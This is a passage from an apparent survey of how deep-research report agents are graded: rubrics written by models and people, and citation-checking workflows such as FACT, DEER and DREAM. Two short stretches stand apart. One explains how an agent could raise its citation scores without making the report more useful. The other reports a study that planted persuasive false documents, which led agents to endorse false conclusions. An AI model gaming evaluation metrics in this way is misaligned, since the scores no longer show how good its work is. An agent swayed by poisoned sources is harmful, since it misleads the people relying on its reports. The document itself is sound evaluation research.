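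Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each pair, using only the user's instruction, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each judge then chose the better response under three conditions. Seven judges took part, including these five:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
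| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time. All seven judges did better with their own rubric than with none, but a human rubric added another 22 to 28 points.

Sampling more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself, but 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric.

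A model's rubric can reverse a verdict. In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The model's rubric tests the arithmetic instead, so the judge rejects the response that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3%. The same omission would matter for research reports, because a good report sometimes has to explain that the question is based on a mistake or that the evidence can't settle it.

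Zhang and colleagues also matched the model-written criteria against the human ones. The best of five generation methods recovered 54% of the human criteria. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the model's criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The team calls these "hallucinations", which seems too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if it isn't on the annotators' final list.

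The gap is probably smaller for ordinary tasks, because the team picked pairs in which appearances mislead. This is also why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. In addition, the test counts the response people preferred as correct, and human-written criteria are closer to human preferences. Still, neither point easily explains why two human-written criteria beat a full model-written rubric.

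A poor rubric can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another test of LLM judges, fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used naively generated rubrics.

### What is wrong with the model's criteria?

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared model-written rubrics with the human-written ones in ResearchRubrics and HealthBench. Given only the query, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, wrote rubrics that were mostly sensible but generic.

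In one HealthBench query, a woman is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric lists specific complications and what to do about them, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. It also deducts points for suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. The model's criteria are urgent transfer, a list of warning signs and clear steps for arranging transport, and a generic response could meet most of them.

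The model's rubric also has a more basic fault. All five of its negative items describe good behaviour, such as avoiding home treatment of complications, so a response loses points for doing the right thing. The positive items total 17 points and the negative ones −17, so a response that does everything right scores zero. If such mistakes were common, they would help explain why responses written by physicians averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics, compared with 0.366 under the human ones. A larger model would probably make this mistake less often.

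Dhole addresses this by finding similar queries that already have human rubrics and showing those rubrics to the model as examples. The share of human criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%. On HealthBench, the rank correlation between scores under the model's rubrics and scores under the human ones rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.55. But the model also repeated itself more, for example by rewarding a response for recommending transfer and also penalising it for failing to, which counts the same point twice. The method also needs existing human rubrics, so it reduces the human work without removing it.

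### A test on research reports

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* measures how well a model's criteria separate good research reports from worse ones, which *RubricBench* and *RubricRAG* do not. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts voting on each pair. The researchers set aside a tenth of the queries to test different ways of picking the report that people preferred.

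| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 scoring each report without a rubric | 60.3% |
| Rubric written by GPT-5 for each query | 60.8% |
| Rubric from a model trained on the experts' preferences | 65.7% |

The experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of comparisons. The pairs were hard to compare because the team kept only the two best reports for each query.

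A general rubric written by people did no better than chance, so human authorship isn't enough by itself. But GPT-5 judged hardly any better with its own rubrics than with none. The clear improvement came from the model trained on experts' choices, although no expert wrote any of its criteria. That improvement still depended on human judgment, but experts' choices are much easier to collect than written criteria.

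The table has no entry for human rubrics written for each query, like those in ResearchRubrics. Without one, the size of the human advantage on research reports is unknown, and *RubricBench*'s 22 to 28 points is likely an overestimate. The studies do agree that human criteria are better. A model that sees only the question writes criteria that are about as good as no rubric or somewhat better, and it misses much of what people would ask for.

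### Filtering by consensus

An alternative to writing better criteria is to generate far too many and throw most of them away. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, took 104 queries from users of a financial research service and collected reports on each from ten commercial agents. Models read the reports and proposed 14,450 yes/no criteria, about 139 per query. The team then applied two filters:

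- **Consistency.** Three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) apply the criterion to all ten reports. It survives only if they agree on every report. This left 3,687 criteria.
- **Distinguishability.** At least one report must pass the criterion and at least one must fail it. This left 2,600, or 25 per query.

The second filter kept the ten agents in the same order but widened the gap between the best and worst pass rates from 26 to 36 percentage points. The final rates ranged from 58.6% for Kimi to 22.2% for Perplexity.

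Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, marked a sample of 4,052 verdicts to check the judges. Luan and colleagues highlight agreement of 98.67%, but this counts only the 71% of verdicts on which all three analysts agreed with each other and all three judges did too. On the full sample, the analysts' majority verdict matched the judges' majority verdict 90.4% of the time. That is still good, and on average an analyst and a judge agreed slightly more often (85%) than two analysts did (81%).

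However, the analysts checked only whether the judges applied the criteria correctly, not whether the criteria are true or worth applying. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold" but explain that they mean reproducible and informative rather than proven correct.

The criteria come from the reports being tested, so this loop uses no outside evidence. Suppose four of the ten reports give the same wrong profit figure, and a model turns that figure into a criterion. The criterion passes both filters, because the judges can easily agree on which reports contain the figure, and six reports don't. Those six then lose a mark for omitting the wrong figure.

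The method also misses almost anything that all ten reports leave out. Of the 1,087 criteria that failed the second filter, all ten reports passed 1,056 and all ten failed the other 31. The models rarely wrote a criterion that no report met, and when they did, the filter removed it. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank these ten agents, because a criterion that they all fail can't separate them. But it makes the pass rate a poor measure of how close an agent comes to what an expert would want.

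### Criteria from Wikipedia

A model can also write criteria from sources outside the reports. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent with search tools to look up the expected answers, while *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relies on Wikipedia. *DRBench Pro* has 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, or about 306 per task, compared with 26 in ResearchRubrics.

The team begins with 48 Wikipedia articles, two in each of 24 subject areas. From each article, the pipeline follows links up to three steps out, and Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which to keep, producing a tree of about 1,500 articles. Claude then picks three groups of ten branches from the tree. Each group becomes a task, for which Claude writes a natural research question that doesn't list the articles. Each link in the group becomes a criterion for checking whether the report covers the relationship between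 the two linked articles. Claude writes each criterion from the relevant Wikipedia text, so, unlike in RACE, anyone can look up its source.

Counting the criteria that a report satisfies would treat a report that skims ten topics like one that explores three in detail. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate two scores. *Breadth* gives the ten branches equal weight. *Depth* rewards a report for following a chain of related facts, and reduces the credit for later links if an earlier one is missing. The overall score for a task is the geometric mean:

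$$S = \sqrt{B \cdot D}$$

A report that scores 20% for breadth and 80% for depth gets 40% overall, below the ordinary average of 50%, so an agent can't fully make up for weakness in one with strength in the other. Claude Opus 5 came first among 16 agents, with 57.0%.

Three experts also rated 72 reports on 12 of the tasks. Within each task, the overall score had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with their ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.60 for a simple count of satisfied criteria. Most rubric benchmarks use a count or a weighted sum, so even hundreds of well-sourced criteria can produce a score that matches expert ratings only moderately if the scoring ignores how the criteria fit together.

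Drawing criteria from Wikipedia makes them traceable, but it doesn't ensure they are relevant. Huang and colleagues reviewed all 144 questions by hand and rated every one good for research value, but the criteria are harder to defend. In a sample of 24 tasks, 5,945 of the 7,385 linked articles (80%) were three steps from the starting article. One starting article is about Lew Grade, a British television executive. Three steps could lead from him to *The Prisoner*, a series his company made, then to its star, Patrick McGoohan, and then to *Braveheart*, a film McGoohan appeared in decades later. Claude selects links for relevance, so it might well reject this chain. But few readers would mind if a report on Grade left out most of what is three links away, and a concise report that does so will score badly.

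Which model builds the tasks also affects the results. Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten of the tasks from the same starting articles, using Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude, and tested four agents on both versions.

| Agent | Tasks built by Claude Opus 4.8 | Tasks built by Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% |

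The agents' ranking stayed the same, but all four lost 12 to 18 points, and Claude's lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to show that Claude benefits from tasks built by an earlier Claude, but the drop in all four scores is harder to attribute to the small sample. Both models worked from Wikipedia, yet they produced tests of quite different difficulty, so 57% coverage on *DRBench Pro* means 57% of what Claude Opus 4.8 included.

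## How does a citation workflow work, and how reliable is it?

RACE removes a report's citations before the judge reads it, so a report with broken links could still score well. DeepResearch Bench therefore has a second score, FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), which comes from a citation workflow.

### From a report to two numbers

Du and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model than their RACE judge, wherever FACT needs a model. The workflow has five steps:

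1. The model lists every statement in the report that has a citation, along with the web address it cites.
2. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one of them.
3. A tool called Jina Reader fetches the text of each cited page.
4. The model decides whether the text gives enough evidence for the statement. The only possible answers are "support" and "not support".
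5. FACT works out *citation accuracy*, the share of pairs that pass, and *effective citations*, the number that pass.

Suppose a report on TikTok's legal status yields 40 pairs, and eight are removed because they repeat a fact from the same page. If the pages support 24 of the remaining 32, citation accuracy is 24/32, or 75%, and the report has 24 effective citations.

Over a whole benchmark of $|T|$ tasks, the two numbers are

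$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}} \qquad \text{effective citations} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} N_{s,t}$$

where $N_{u,t}$ is the number of unique pairs in the report for task $t$ and $N_{s,t}$ is the number that pass. A report without any citable statements gets an accuracy of 0.

Accuracy is the average of each report's percentage, so a report with four citations counts as much as one with a hundred. Suppose 24 of an agent's 32 pairs pass on one task, 4 of 4 pass on the next, and it cites nothing on a third. Its accuracy is (75 + 100 + 0)/3, or 58%, although 78% of all its pairs pass. It averages 28/3, or 9.3, effective citations per task.

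An agent can easily raise one number at the expense of the other:

| What the agent does | Pairs | Pairs that pass | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 32 | 24 | 75% | 24 |
| Cites only its ten safest claims | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Adds 40 hasty citations, half of them good | 72 | 44 | 61% | 44 |

Real agents differ in this way too. In the original results, Google's averaged 111 effective citations at 81% accuracy, and Perplexity's 31 at 90%.

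An agent can also raise both numbers without making its report more useful. FACT merges repeated facts only when they cite the same page, so an agent that cites three pages for one well-known fact gets three effective citations. An agent could also copy sentences straight from its sources. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found signs of this when people graded four search engines that write their own answers. Engines with more accurate citations tended to give answers that people found less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. The paper suggests this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, including parts that had little to do with the question. That explanation is plausible, though four engines are a small sample.

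### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues also defined the two measures that most citation scores are based on. *Citation recall* is the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their statement. People made these judgments in the original study. A month later, Gao, Yen and colleagues automated them in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023).

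They treat each sentence as a statement $s_i$ with a set of cited passages $C_i$. A model trained to tell whether one text follows from another supplies the verdict $\phi(p, s)$, which is 1 if passage $p$ supports statement $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. Recall for one statement is

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

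In words, a statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, support all of it. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1$$

which means that it can't support the statement alone and the other citations manage without it. A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. The scores for a response are the averages over its statements and its citations.

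Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so recall is 1 and both citations count as precise. Adding a third source, about bicycle repair, would leave recall at 1 but lower precision to 2/3.

FACT could give this sentence a very different result because it tests each pair separately. Both pairs fail if the model extracts the sentence whole, but both pass if it splits the sentence into two claims, each with its own source. A FACT score therefore depends partly on how finely the model divides the text.

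The formula for precision can count a source as irrelevant even when a reader might find it useful. This happens if the first source covers both benefits of cycling and the second covers only cholesterol. *ALiiCE* (2024) shows the problem in a real example and addresses it by splitting sentences into atomic claims, each stating a single fact.

FACT's citation accuracy resembles precision, but FACT has no equivalent of recall. A report with 32 cited statements gets the same score whether it has no uncited statements or 200. In *Wyvern*, Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) show how much uncited text can matter. Recall for reports from their own system was 73.8% over all claims, but 94.6% when they left out paragraphs without citations.

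### Which claims get checked?

Few writers cite a source for every sentence. Often a single link at the end of a paragraph covers all of it, and later paragraphs build on the same source without citing it again. A workflow therefore needs a rule for deciding which sentences a citation covers, and the choice can change the score a lot.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) extracts pairs with a parser instead of a language model. The parser is an ordinary program that breaks a report into its formatting elements and picks out the citations, including numbered references, footnotes and links. It then splits the text into sentences. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage.

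A parser always extracts the same pairs from the same report, which a language model might not. But it can't determine which sentences the writer meant a citation to cover. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and a link after the last one, and the linked page supports only the last. If a language model pairs the link with only that sentence, the paragraph scores 1 out of 1. The parser pairs the link with all three sentences, so the paragraph scores 1 out of 3. The judge also receives each sentence without the ones around it, so it may be unclear what "it" or "this law" refers to.

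DEER's claim checker uses a model to work out which earlier sentences a sentence depends on. The sentence then inherits their citations. Han and colleagues write the set of sources to check as

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

where $C(s_i)$ is the set of sources that sentence $s_i$ cites itself and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences it depends on.

In their example, a report cites a source for the claim that multi-junction solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductor materials, and the next paragraph adds that solar farms will need less land. Both of these claims inherit the citation. A further claim, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, doesn't depend on any cited sentence, so there is no source to check it against.

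DEER sorts claims into six types and checks three of them, which are claims with their own citation, claims that inherit one from the same section and claims that inherit one from an earlier section. It doesn't check summaries of the report itself, claims that need no citation or claims with no traceable source.

Han and colleagues argue that the workflow tolerates mistakes in tracing these links, since a claim passes only if the inherited source supports it. This protects against false passes, but a claim with a good source elsewhere in the report will still fail if the model picks the wrong earlier sentence. A strict test can also fail reasonable inferences. For example, if the page about laboratory efficiency never mentions land, the claim about solar farms would fail.

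The team compared each step with experts' annotations. In the chosen setup, GPT-5-mini found 91% of the claims the experts had found. It was apparently less reliable at deciding whether a claim is one of the three checkable types (F1 of 79%) than at deciding whether the sources support it (F1 of 87%).

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests cited and uncited statements separately. For each cited statement, GPT-4o finds the most relevant passage on the cited page and checks whether the statement is consistent with it. For uncited statements, a model first removes those that are common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each check every remaining statement on the web three times, and the majority verdict of the six is used.

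The second test measures factual correctness, not citation support, so its results aren't comparable with those of the first. For OpenAI's agent, 79% of cited statements matched their sources and 96% of uncited ones passed the vote. This doesn't show that uncited claims are more reliable, because agents may well leave out citations mainly for easy facts, and a cited page can fail to support a true claim. The six votes are also not fully independent, because they come from two models by the same developer.

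| Workflow | What extracts the claims | What happens to uncited claims |
|---|---|---|
| FACT | Language model | Left out |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | Parser | Take the citation that closes the passage |
| DEER | Language model | Inherit citations from sentences they depend on |
| ReportBench | Language model | Six votes by models with web access |

### Dead links, paywalls and PDFs

All these workflows have to read the cited page, and sometimes they can't. The page may have disappeared, or the site may block automated visitors or require a subscription.

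FACT's only verdicts are "support" and "not support", and Du and colleagues don't specify what happens to a page that Jina Reader fails to fetch. Suppose four of the 32 pairs in the TikTok report point to unreadable pages. If these count as "not support", accuracy is 24/32, or 75%. If they are excluded, it is 24/28, or 86%.

Onweller and colleagues avoid the ambiguity with three separate scores. *Link Works* records whether the page loads, *Relevant Content* whether it is on the same topic as the claim, and *Fact Check* whether it supports the claim. Missing pages, timeouts, paywalls and blocked visits all fail *Link Works*. The system retries a page up to five times so that a temporary error doesn't count as a dead link.

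Link failures were rare for most models. GPT-5.4 had one in 2,159 checks, but 19% of the links from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, failed. A failed link isn't always the agent's fault. The link may lead to a paywalled newspaper article that a subscriber could use to confirm the claim, or the page may have disappeared between writing and grading, which a frozen copy of the web would prevent. A paywalled page may also load normally but show only its first paragraph, so the link wrongly passes and the claim probably fails.

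PDFs cause problems because they are often long and hard to convert into clean text. When Motetti and colleagues' system gathers sources, it uses a dedicated PDF converter. A model then scores how complete each extracted text is, and the system discards documents that score too low. Graders could use the same completeness check to report "unreadable" separately from "not supported".

Long pages are a problem even when the conversion works. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) for their relevance check, which is usually enough to identify the topic. But if Fact Check used the same limit, it would miss any figure that appears after the cutoff. DEER instead searches the document for passages related to the claim and gives the judge only those. This lowered F1 from 92% to 87%, presumably because the search sometimes missed the relevant passage, but it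 made checking much cheaper.

### How well do models judge support?

Du and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments with people's on 100 randomly chosen pairs. The model agreed with 96% of the human "support" labels and 92% of the "not support" labels. This is good agreement, though the second figure may depend on very few pairs. If people marked 25 of the 100 as "not support", 92% would mean only two disagreements. The comparison also doesn't cover claims that the model failed to extract.

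A much harder test gave worse results. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) produced one long report on 25 topics, from calculus to sourdough baking, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. The 19 kinds of error included wrong dates, reversed causes and links to pages on another subject. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a textbook page that describes it as an infinite one.

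The report contains 624 claim–source pairs. Eight judges decided whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, which makes 1,248 decisions per judge. To establish the correct answers, six models labelled every pair, and a human reviewer then checked all the labels and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

The F1 scores below are for passing citations.

| Judge | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa |
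|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |

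The confidence intervals for support all overlap, so the study doesn't show which judge is best at assessing it. Larger models had no clear advantage. The two models with the top score in a column, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six that helped label the answers, which may have raised their scores. On the disputed support labels, which a person settled, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672 and GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, at 0.780.

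Relevance scores varied more, and all eight judges were too strict, passing between 43% and 72% of sources when the correct figure was 79%. Leung and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to their own instructions, which ask whether a relevant source provides supporting information and so blur the two tests.

The judges were good at catching planted errors. They rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest changes and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth. They were worse at recognising good citations, rejecting between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of them. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the judges are too strict.

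That is true of rates but not always of raw counts. Only 18.4% of the pairs, or about 115, had support, so even a small error rate on the other 509 can produce many errors. The published figures imply that GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected about 54 pairs and wrongly accepted 12, while GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 21 and wrongly accepted 71. They were right on 89% and 85% of pairs respectively, but a judge that rejected every pair would be right on 82%.

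In an ordinary report most citations are good, so strictness would do more damage. Suppose the sources really support 75% of a report's pairs. With the error rates from each study, the measured citation accuracy would be:

| Judge | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Du and colleagues) | 4% | 8% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Leung and colleagues) | 18% | 14% | 65% |
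| GPT-OSS-120B (Leung and colleagues) | 47% | 2% | 40% |

The rates from a single report full of planted errors may not carry over to normal reports, and the true spread is probably smaller. But an absolute figure such as "60% of citations hold up" means little without the judge's error rates. Comparisons between agents are safer if the same judge grades them all and makes similar mistakes on each agent's reports.

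### Does more searching make citations worse?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports in response to 130 queries from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of sources were relevant, but Fact Check scores ranged from 39% to 77%.

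The team then limited two of the models to different numbers of tool calls, such as searches and page visits. The Fact Check scores fell steeply:

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22, an average of 42. Links kept working and sources stayed relevant. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, since a model with more sources to combine is more likely to mix up which claim came from which source.

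The evidence that scores fall as tool calls increase is fairly convincing, since both models decline almost steadily. The size of the drop is much less certain because it depends heavily on the scores at 2 and 150 calls. Between 10 and 100 calls, GPT-5.4 lost only 9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of pairs at each depth, and a report based on two tool calls can't cite many pages, so GPT-5.4's 78.6% at that depth could be as few as 11 pairs out of 14. The low score at 150 calls also fits poorly with the main comparison, in which the commercial models made between 73 and 211 calls and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%.

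Overload is one possible explanation. Another is that an agent that reads more makes more specific claims, which are harder to support than general ones. It may also write longer passages before each citation, so the parser would attach the citation to more sentences it was never meant to cover. Counting pairs and sentences per citation at each depth would help separate these explanations.

Fact Check, despite its name, measures citation support. A claim fails if the cited page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge's verdict is uncertain. So GPT-5.4's 16.7% doesn't mean that five out of six claims were false. The judge probably also failed some claims that the pages did support. Leung and colleagues used the same workflow, and if the Fact Check judge was as strict as theirs, the real level of support was higher than the scores show at every depth.

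## Which defects does each method miss?

A direct way to find out what a grading method misses is to plant a defect in a report and see whether the score falls. Ben Avraham and colleagues planted outdated facts, faulty reasoning and false claims. They compared DeepResearch Bench's two scores, RACE and FACT, with their own evaluator, DREAM (Deep Research Evaluation with Agentic Metrics).

### An evaluator that can search

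Research agents can search the web, but the models that grade them usually can't. Ben Avraham and colleagues think this is why graders overlook so many errors. They propose *capability parity*, which means giving the grader abilities similar to the agent's.

In DREAM, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 researches the question and writes criteria without looking at any report. It can search the web, research papers and code. Three of DREAM's scores matter for the experiments:

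- **Key-information coverage.** The agent turns the essential facts it finds into yes/no questions, such as whether the report gives the current deadline. A model then checks the report against them, and the score is the share that pass.
- **Reasoning quality.** The agent writes challenging questions about the topic, each with a plan for what to extract from the report, what to look up and how to compare the two. An agent with search tools carries out the plan. It starts from 10 and deducts points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence.
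- **Factuality.** A model picks the 30 most important factual claims, with or without citations, and searches for evidence for and against each one. The searches are neutral ("current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%") so that they don't just find pages that agree.

DREAM also scores writing, citations and the reputation of the cited websites. It is still a closed loop, but the facts in its criteria come from the web instead of the model's memory.

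### Outdated reports

The team chose 20 questions on which the facts had recently changed, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States. An open-source agent wrote three reports on each question. The first used everything available in December 2025. The team told the agent to use information only up to January 2025 for the second and January 2024 for the third, and removed later pages from its search results.

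| Latest information | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight | DREAM coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| January 2025 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| January 2024 | 44.8 | 41.7 | 22.3 |

RACE scores hardly changed when reports were almost a year out of date, because its criteria list topics instead of facts. For TikTok, the criteria cover whether the report identifies the law, explains the deadline and discusses the lawsuits, so a report from the previous January can meet them with the wrong deadline. On a question about the current pope, RACE's comprehensiveness score rose from 48.3 to 53.8 when the report stopped at January 2025, three months before Pope Francis died, while DREAM's coverage score fell from 64 to 0.

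The average stayed perfectly flat partly by coincidence. Comprehensiveness rose on ten questions and fell on ten, but on one of them, about an American bitcoin reserve, it jumped from 48.3 to 79.2. RACE compares each report with a reference, so a score of 79.2 means the report got almost four times as many points as the reference, which suggests something was wrong with the reference. Without that question, the average falls from 50.1 to 48.5, which is still a small drop, about half a point out of ten on the judge's own scale.

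DREAM's score fell on 18 of the 20 questions, but its checklist almost guaranteed this. At least seven of the 14 items for TikTok concern events after January 1, 2025, such as the Supreme Court upholding the law. A report that stopped on that date could hardly score above 50, and the one tested scored exactly 50. The checklist is meant to catch outdated reports, but the drop would be much smaller on a subject that changes slowly. The items also check only whether the current fact is present, so a report that gives both the old and the new deadline might pass.

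### Faulty reasoning

For each of ten questions, including how a 10% price cut would affect sales, the same open-source agent wrote a sound report and a flawed one from the same sources. The flawed reports contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences and cherry-picked evidence, but they still read smoothly. Their RACE scores were 9.1% lower on average than those of the sound reports, though several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones. DREAM's reasoning score was 40.1% lower for the flawed reports.

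RACE scores an overall impression of, say, how deeply a report analyses a market. A fluent argument can seem deep even when its conclusion only repeats its premise. DREAM's evaluator has to extract the steps of the argument and compare them with outside evidence, which makes a missing step easier to notice.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because RACE's formula compresses differences. Suppose a sound report and the reference both average 8.0 out of ten, giving a RACE score of 50. A 9.1% drop takes the score to 45.5, which means the judge lowered the report's average to about 6.7, a 17% drop. DREAM's scoring instructions also deduct points for unsupported inferences, one of the flaws the team planted. DREAM still looks better at detecting these flaws, but probably by less than the gap between 9% and 40% suggests.

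### False claims with matching citations

To test FACT, the team collected true and false versions of 15 claims, each version with a web page that supports it. One false claim is that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles, a rule of thumb that no longer applies to modern cars. Another, based on a 2019 study, is that 46% of bitcoin transactions are illegal.

As true claims were gradually replaced with false ones, FACT's citation accuracy stayed at about 100%, even when every claim was false. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the number of false claims.

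FACT couldn't have reacted, because the team chose pages that matched the claims. The experiment is therefore more of a demonstration than a test, but it shows why citation support can't establish factual correctness. One depends on the cited page and the other on the world, so all four combinations are possible:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited page supports it** | Synthetic oil can last 7,500 miles, citing a current car guide | Oil lasts only 3,000 miles, citing a page that repeats the old rule |
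| **The cited page doesn't support it** | Synthetic oil can last 7,500 miles, citing a page about tyres | Oil lasts only 3,000 miles, citing a page about tyres |

A citation check can determine whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the claim is true. If a report cites a page describing a rule that has since changed, "supported" is the correct verdict even though the claim is out of date. A more capable judge would reach the same verdict, because the page doesn't contain the information that would expose the error. High citation accuracy is therefore evidence that a report's claims are true only to the extent that its sources are reliable.

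Agents can be misled by false sources. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote convincing documents that supported false conclusions on 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Adding one such document to the material an agent could find raised the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%. The documents usually looked like research papers from respected institutions, so ordinary misinformation may be less persuasive. But if an agent found such a document on the web and cited it accurately, a citation check would count the citation as a success.

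### How strong is the case for DREAM?

Ben Avraham and colleagues also asked people to rate DREAM's criteria for relevance, clarity and verifiability, and to rate the plans for checking the reasoning questions. The ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Who wrote the criteria | Coverage criteria | Reasoning criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Agent without search | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Agent with search | 0.92 | 0.93 |

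Search accounted for most of the improvement in the coverage criteria, raising the verifiability rating from 0.75 to 0.91. Working in several steps helped the reasoning criteria more than search did. However, people rated only the criteria they were shown, so a checklist could get a high rating and still leave out something essential. The comparison also has no human-written criteria.

The experiments are small, with 20 questions, ten pairs of reports and 15 pairs of claims, and DREAM's developers designed all of them. Most of the false claims are famous myths, such as a flat Earth or people using only 10% of their brains. A good model could reject many of these from memory, so the experiment doesn't show that search made the difference. The checkers were also given the claims directly, so they did not have to find them in a long report.

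The factuality score has a gap too. DREAM labels each claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and calculates

$$F = \frac{N_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partial}}}{N_{\text{supported}} + N_{\text{partial}} + N_{\text{contradicted}}}$$

Suppose that 14 of the 30 claims are supported, four are partially supported, two are contradicted and ten are unverifiable. The unverifiable claims are excluded, so the score is (14 + 4 × 0.5)/20, or 80%. An invented statistic that no web page mentions would probably be classed as unverifiable, so it would not lower the score.

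DREAM can also be misled by bad search results. In the study of misleading documents, Zhu, Li and colleagues had a second agent check the finished reports claim by claim, using the same search results as the first. This reduced false conclusions but didn't eliminate them. An evaluator that finds the same bad page as the agent may well make the same mistake.

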